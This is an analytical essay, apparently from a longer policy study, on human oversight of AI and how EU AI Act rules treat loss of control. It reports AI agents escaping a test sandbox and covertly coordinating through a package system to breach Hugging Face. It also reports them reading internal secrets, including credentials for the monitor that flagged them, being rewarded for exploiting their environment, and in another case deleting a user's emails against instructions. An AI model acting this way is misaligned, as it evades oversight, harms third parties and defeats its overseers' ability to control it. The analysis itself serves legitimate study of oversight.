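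According to Green, restricting solely automated decisions changes little, because a person already makes the final decision in most of the disputed uses, such as criminal justice and child welfare. Giving people discretion did not reliably help either. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A judge who detains more people may just weigh the risks differently, so the racial disparity is stronger evidence that oversight failed.

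Research on "meaningful" involvement was also discouraging. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong results more, and automation bias persisted after training. One evaluation was more encouraging, finding that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

Green also objected that oversight rules help institutions adopt bad tools and then blame the employees who use them. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

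Green used "human oversight" to mean only judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result. His findings therefore concern the official in case A, who signs claims after seeing a score, and not the office's power to withdraw the software.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay, then trained models to predict the results. In the summer of 2023, they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if they were hiring or lending. The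 professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

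The professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were far apart, and they followed the fair model no more than the generic one. The models still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not remove bias based on nationality.

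Automation bias does not explain this, because the professionals disagreed with the model almost as often as they agreed with it. An inspector who saw officials in case A depart from 45% of scores would probably conclude that oversight was working well, but bias in the scores could still affect the outcomes.

The payment scheme weakens the result somewhat, because the generic model seemed to predict performance better than the fair one, which gave the professionals a financial reason to follow it. But real employers may have the same reason. In interviews afterwards, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

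### Who defers to the machine, and when

Other hiring studies found far more deference. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports one such result. How much such results show depends on the experiment's design. In a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants who followed the recommendation were not passing over anyone better and had little else to go on.

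*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave crowdworkers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of professionals doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for case A if the official is experienced and cares about getting claims right.

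The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. An office that asks staff to justify in writing each time they override the AI, but not each time they agree with it, therefore makes deference more likely.

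### A worked example with 10,000 claims

Suppose the software in case A proposes to grant or refuse each of 10,000 claims, and 10% of its proposals are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong proposals and overturns 2% of the correct ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

The software makes 1,000 errors, and the reviewer catches 400 of them, which leaves 600. But the reviewer also overturns 180 of the 9,000 correct proposals, so the office ends up with 780 wrong decisions. Review has reduced the number of wrong decisions by 22%, even though the reviewer caught 40% of the software's errors.

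If *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of correct proposals that they overturn, then the share of decisions that are wrong after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the starting case | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Correct proposals overturned | Wrong after review |
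| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| Reviewer catches 10% of errors | 1,000 | 100 | 180 | 1,080 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of errors | 1,000 | 800 | 180 | 380 |
| Reviewer overturns 0.5% of correct proposals | 1,000 | 400 | 45 | 645 |
| Reviewer overturns 5% of correct proposals | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Software is wrong 2% of the time | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 |
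| Software is wrong 30% of the time | 3,000 | 1,200 | 140 | 1,940 |

Review helps only if the reviewer catches more errors than they create. With the starting rates for catching errors and overturning correct decisions, the same reviewer improves the results if the software is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time, but makes them worse if it is wrong less often.

This adds to Havens's 2017 warning about people who sit beside a system that works 99% of the time. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer would leave 258 wrong decisions in 10,000, while one who approved everything would leave 100. Approving everything would then be better for claimants as a group as long as the software stayed that accurate, but nobody would notice if it got worse.

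The number of overrides is limited evidence of how well a reviewer catches errors. The reviewer in the starting case overrides 580 proposals. Overriding 580 at random would catch about 58 errors, create about 522 and leave roughly 1,460 wrong decisions. Green reports that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, and an office that responded with a quota for overrides could easily do harm. A very low override rate does, however, limit how many errors reviewers can have caught. If 10% of the profiles in Poland's job centres were wrong, the clerks, who refused under 1% of them, cannot have caught more than a tenth of the errors.

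The example counts all errors equally, although a wrongly refused claim may leave someone unable to pay rent, while a wrongly granted one costs the office money. It also doesn't show who benefits from the 400 corrections. They could all go to claimants the reviewer finds sympathetic, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

### What defenders of oversight propose

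Gaube and colleagues, who defend oversight, judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe, including any risks that human intervention introduces. By that standard, a reviewer who creates more errors than they catch is not overseeing effectively. They disagree with Green largely about how far organisations can improve reviewers' performance.

Some interface changes seem to help. Green himself cited evidence that people do better when they form a preliminary view before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an improvement in parole decisions, whereas earlier findings on explanations were discouraging. An AI system can also give no answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found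 that this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there. A benefits office using this method would have to decide which kind of error is worse.

Training probably helps less than its prominence in the AI Act suggests, since Green found that it reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted more specific help, namely guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Many officials never get such feedback, because they don't hear again from claimants who are wrongly refused and don't appeal.

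The Polish clerks plainly lacked time, but it is unclear whether more time would reduce automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes conflicting evidence on whether time pressure causes it, and the effect may depend on the task. Authority to refuse is of little use to people like the Joint Research Centre's interviewees, who do not want to challenge their employer.

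Checking the institution avoids several of these difficulties. If analysts in case A compared many files and fixed a fault that caused half of the errors, the office would be left with 500 wrong decisions without anyone reviewing individual claims. Adding the reviewer from the starting case would reduce this only to 490. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* makes a compatible legal argument that good monitoring under Article 14 may protect people better than the human involvement in every decision that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand.

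Green wanted to go further and make agencies justify using an algorithm at all. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, then publish this justification and wait for democratic approval. Under Asilomar's principle 16, humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, and Green's proposal would establish who makes that choice and how.

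Individual review can also be defended for reasons other than catching errors. *Better together*, on fairness in the AI Act, includes accountability and empathy among the aims of oversight. A claimant may reasonably want an official who can listen and must answer for the decision, even if the official is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep a person in case A, but a weak one in case B, the company with the cost-cutting agent, where the typical harm is a deleted backup.

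### How people supervise agents

In most of the studies above, people judged a recommendation. People who supervise AI agents instead have to approve actions, often many in a row, and the first substantial data on how they do this appeared in 2026.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. People who could set standing rules beforehand blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly said yes when asked. Participants felt equally in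 control under all the arrangements, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much control they had.

The study is small, and 39% of the actions in it were overreach, which kept the task interesting. Real supervisors see far less overreach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the actions were harmless.

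Anthropic's experiment provides stronger evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these requests, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

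In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 professional developers who work with their own agents and found a similar gap. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Careful code review can miss a file deletion or a leaked password, since these may leave no trace in the code. The sample was not representative, and the data are self-reported.

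Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

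People seem to engage more with larger questions. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its individual requests. They may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, so this doesn't prove that people spot danger when they review plans. But it suggests that the company in case B would get more thought from its staff by asking them to review ten plans than a thousand commands.

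### Missing a bad action and losing control

A reviewer can fail to protect individuals without anyone losing control of the system, as in Poland. People can also lose control even when reviewers stop the harm they see. Staff in case B might refuse every harmful action they see while the agent uses permitted steps to acquire accounts that nobody knows how to close.

In case A, a reviewer who caught 90% of errors would be a great success. In case B, suppose that 10 of the agent's 10,000 actions would do serious and irreversible damage, and that staff have an independent 90% chance of catching each one. They would have only about a 35% chance of catching all ten, so their average accuracy matters less than whether the company can contain any that get through.

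The best evidence that people retain some control is that they interrupt AI systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let its coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. In the EU expert group's terms, these users moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

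That reading is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). They were mostly steering an agent that responded to them. The model that powers the agent classified the reasons, and the data cover only one company's products.

In separate data on businesses that build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If the company's agent had the same mix, about 80 of its 10,000 actions would need careful review beforehand, which is feasible. But identifying those 80 in advance is difficult because a prompt may not show what a command does.

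Refusing an action may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if the user objected to the result. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. An agent can act against its instructions, and a person who relies on them may find this out too late.

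None of these experiments tested whether people could control an agent that worked against its supervisors. They show that human approval is a weak safeguard even when the agent is not trying to hide anything, so it can hardly be the main protection against one that is. But they do not show that a company could not shut such an agent down by other means.

Legal writers disagree about whether Article 14 could work for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the article naively assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can do much of the overseeing beforehand, by how they set the agent up, and that this is compatible with the article. In case B, that would mean restricting the agent's access before it starts work. This works only if the agent cannot get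 round the restrictions, and the company that deploys it is poorly placed to find out what a very capable model can do.

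## 2021–2026: loss of control in EU rules for general-purpose models

A company that buys an AI agent can rarely find out what the model inside it is capable of, but the model's developer can. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to look for serious risks and reduce them. Most of these developers have signed a code under which people losing control of the model is one of those risks. The duties are in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. That chapter is separate from Article 14 on human oversight.

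### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI systems by their intended purpose, so a language model that could write poems or screen job applicants would become high-risk only once someone sold or used it for a high-risk purpose. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, asked the Commission to bring general-purpose systems into the Act. It later argued that the burden would otherwise fall on smaller European companies that build products on large models and cannot fix the models' faults.

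In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that selling a general-purpose system should not by itself bring it under the AI Act. France reversed this when it took the chair in 2022. The position the Council adopted that December would have applied the high-risk requirements, in adapted form, to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. Those requirements included human oversight, so Article 14 might have covered such systems if the Council's version had become law.

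Large developers resisted strict rules for general-purpose models. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine published the next year, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft also wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever put a model to a high-risk use.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Parliament was still working out its position. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted one of the Asilomar principles and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Principle 16 had left the choice about delegating to "humans" without specifying which ones. The institute, which had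 organised the Asilomar conference, now applied the idea to whether powerful AI should be built at all, and ruled out unelected tech leaders as the people to decide.

The members of Parliament in charge of the Act replied with a letter in April. They agreed with some of the institute's concerns, but not with its more alarmist statements, and promised rules for "foundation models", a common name for large general-purpose models. That month a group of researchers including Timnit Gebru also argued against leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act, but for different reasons. Their main argument was that developers build in harms such as bias when they choose their data, and customers cannot remove them later.

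In June 2023 Parliament voted for rules that would have required developers of foundation models to ensure that the models had appropriate levels of predictability, interpretability and "corrigibility", among other qualities. Parliament did not define corrigibility, but AI safety researchers use the word for a system that lets people correct it. This was the closest the legislators had come to asking for control over a model itself rather than over a use of it.

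France, Germany and Italy nearly ended the effort in November 2023. In a joint paper, they opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with the law regulating only applications. France had a domestic developer to protect, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The political agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties, with stricter ones for the most capable models, but left much of the detail to a code of practice that developers would help discuss.

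### Recital 110 and the models it concerns

The wording on control and alignment first appeared in the text that followed this agreement. Recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase is nearly identical to one in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries issued at the UK's AI Safety Summit a month before the agreement. The recital also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, and models that can control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure.

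Under Asilomar's principle 22, systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict control measures. Recital 110 overlaps with this principle, but the summit is a much closer source than a list from 2017, and nothing in the recital points to Asilomar. If any Asilomar principle influenced this part of EU law, it was principle 22, not the one titled "Human Control".

As a recital, this passage imposes no duties, but it can help courts interpret "systemic risk", a term used in the articles. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition does not mention control, so the explicit support for treating loss of control as a systemic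 risk comes from a recital and a voluntary code, not an article.

Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes a model meets this test if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, roughly a thirtieth of that. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says developers must notify it as soon as they know they are developing such a model, so the authorities should hear of the model before it goes on sale.

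Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*
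- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The reporting duty was unusual when it began to apply. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how to do any of this. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for guidance, which independent experts wrote after wide consultation and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with mandatory duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

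These developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of this risk, including misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed.

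The December 2018 draft from the EU's expert group explained how a self-improving system could abandon the values its designers gave it, but the group cut the passage after a bitter internal dispute. Less than seven years later, a document backed by the Commission treated the same danger as a subject for routine assessment.

Before judging any model, a signatory must write a framework that sets out tiers of risk, measured mainly by what a model can do, and the safeguards it will apply at each tier. It then tests the model. For loss of control, the tests cover capabilities, such as whether the model can evade human oversight or copy itself, and tendencies, such as whether it deceives people. The tests have to bring out the model's full abilities, since a model may look safer than it is if testers do not try hard enough. Independent outside evaluators normally have to take part.

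Next the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it is not, the developer must not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. For powerful models, this is the closest that EU rules come to the "whether" in principle 16, but the developer makes the choice, using criteria it wrote itself. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can object that the criteria are too lax, but it has no fixed threshold to compare them with.

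Mitigation covers both the model's behaviour and the developer's security. Under the code, developers should guard against insiders who might steal or sabotage a model, including the model itself. This goes well beyond the OECD's 2024 clause on overriding and retiring systems, which rested on the assumption that a suitable mechanism for doing so would work.

Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model before release and reports serious incidents afterwards. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to property. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer has five days from learning that the model was involved.

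Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories of the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show in another way that it does.

### How these rules differ from Article 14

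| | Article 14 | Article 55 and the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | A high-risk system while people use it | A general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| What brings something under it | The purpose the provider intends | Capability, presumed from the computation used in training |
| Who has to act | The provider builds in the means of oversight, and the deployer appoints overseers | The developer of the model |
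| How people are supposed to keep control | Someone watches the system and can override or stop it | The developer tests whether people could lose control, and reduces the risk |
| When the authorities can enforce it | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Since 2 August 2026 |

Article 14 relies on the stop procedure working when somebody uses it. Under the code, the developer investigates whether it does. Neither provision can replace the other, because a developer that has tested a model thoroughly still does not know how a benefits office will use it, and officials there cannot test it for deception.

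The dates for high-risk systems come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. While the postponement was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Developers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. As a result, the EU can now enforce its loss-of-control rules for the most capable new models, but must wait until December 2027 to enforce its rules on overseeing a scoring program.

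### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, so it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated software environment, to contain the models.

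The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages (Hardwareluxx, *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*). They also used OpenAI's package system as a message board to share technical information and coordinate without human direction (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). They found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and combined them with flaws in the platform's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

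Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and said publicly two days later that its models were responsible. An unreleased research model had carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part.

OpenAI could have stopped the breach much earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from the sandbox. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents later read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded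 agents for exploiting their environment.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on which part of the definition one applies. People at OpenAI were not directing the agents while they moved through Hugging Face's servers. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents could have resisted a shutdown, and the staff who considered one in June left the evaluation running because they thought it safe. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the incident probably counts as a "deviation", which does some harm and is relatively easy to contain. This one was harder to contain than that description implies, because the developer had not yet detected the attack when the victim announced it.

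The staff on call resemble reviewers who approve a dangerous command in experiments. They had the information and authority to stop the agents but misjudged what they saw, so more stop buttons would not have helped.

### Which duties applied to a model under test

Article 55 seems to cover this case directly. It requires the developer to mitigate systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and the code lists both cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The evaluation was the kind of test the code requires, since OpenAI had removed the safeguards to bring out the models' full abilities. Such tests can be dangerous, and the better they bring out a dangerous capability, the more safety depends on the sandbox.

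Article 2 of the Act, however, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to test in isolation, so many lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who reads the Act differently. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

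That reading is awkward because the Act would start to apply only when the agents escaped, not while OpenAI was building the sandbox or when its staff dismissed the June alert. It would cover reporting and repair but not the precautions that could have prevented the break-in. A company with an equally weak sandbox whose agents happened not to escape would have broken no rule.

Other grounds for applying the Act are firmer. GPT-5.6 Sol had been released, so Article 55 arguably covered it wherever OpenAI was running it. This may help only partly, because the unreleased model did most of the work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. A recital of the Act supports this up to a point. It exempts a developer's own model only if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential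 to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that helps to build the next commercial product might not qualify for this exemption.

The reporting duty covers only "serious" incidents. The Act's definition lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Code theft does not obviously fit, although the five-day deadline in the Code of Practice shows that its drafters expected cyberattacks by models to count. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

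Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had briefed the Commission before going public, as had Anthropic, which had found that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). If the five-day deadline ran from 19 July, OpenAI probably met it. But a deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident gives more time to developers that monitor their models poorly.

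In another case, involving the public code library RubyGems, OpenAI sent no formal report, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported, so the missing report does not prove a breach.

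### What the Commission has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in, the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had already applied for a year. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

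The Commission used the mildest of these powers, the request for information, before the end of the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent questions on copyright and transparency to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

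Google disclosed more incidents on 18 September, saying that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the agenda covered "incidents of loss of control of models", whether people can still monitor models, and whether models are improving themselves. By then, EU officials were using "loss of control" to describe actual events, although many of the EU's own experts had found the term unrealistic in 2019.

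Five days later, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient and had sent them formal requests.

It may be an overstatement to say that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November it sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that requests for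 information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible.

Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports but the Commission had no complete picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The scheme depends on developers knowing their models better than anyone else. If she is right, their reports can be no more reliable than their logs, and the AI Office has few other ways to learn of incidents. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

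By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any finding that a developer had broken the Act, or any fine, over these incidents. California acted sooner, suing OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general called the incident "completely foreseeable" and accused the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a faulty environment and without adequate supervision (ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had strengthened safeguards across its research environment. A court can hear the case without first deciding whether a model under test is on the European market.

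### The rules applied to the company's agent

If the cost-cutting agent in case B runs on a model above the threshold, and the model's developer signed the code, the developer should have tested before release whether the model deceives people, evades oversight or resists being shut down. The company could not have run these tests itself, so it benefits from them even though it may never see the results.

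The company has no duties under Article 55, and no rule for general-purpose models stops it from giving the agent far more access than the task needs. If the agent deletes the backups, that is almost certainly not a systemic risk and may not be a serious incident either. The developer would have to report the deletion only if it found out about it and the harm to property were serious.

If the agent instead copied itself to another machine, created accounts that nobody knew about and kept working after staff ended its session, that would be much closer to what the code means by loss of control. The company using the agent would notice before the developer did, if anyone noticed at all, and Article 55 doesn't require that company to tell anyone. The code asks developers to make it easy for customers to report such incidents. The European Commission has also opened a channel for companies that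 build systems on a general-purpose model to report its developer, but a company that only uses an agent isn't one of those companies.

If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer, unlike the company, can cut off access to it. Every copy of the agent that depends on the model then stops making decisions, wherever it is, though jobs it has already scheduled would still run. The developer could not do this if the company had downloaded an openly available model and ran it on its own machines. An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from Article 55, so its developer would still have to assess the risk of losing control. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but an agent already running on someone else's computer would keep running until the people there managed to stop it.
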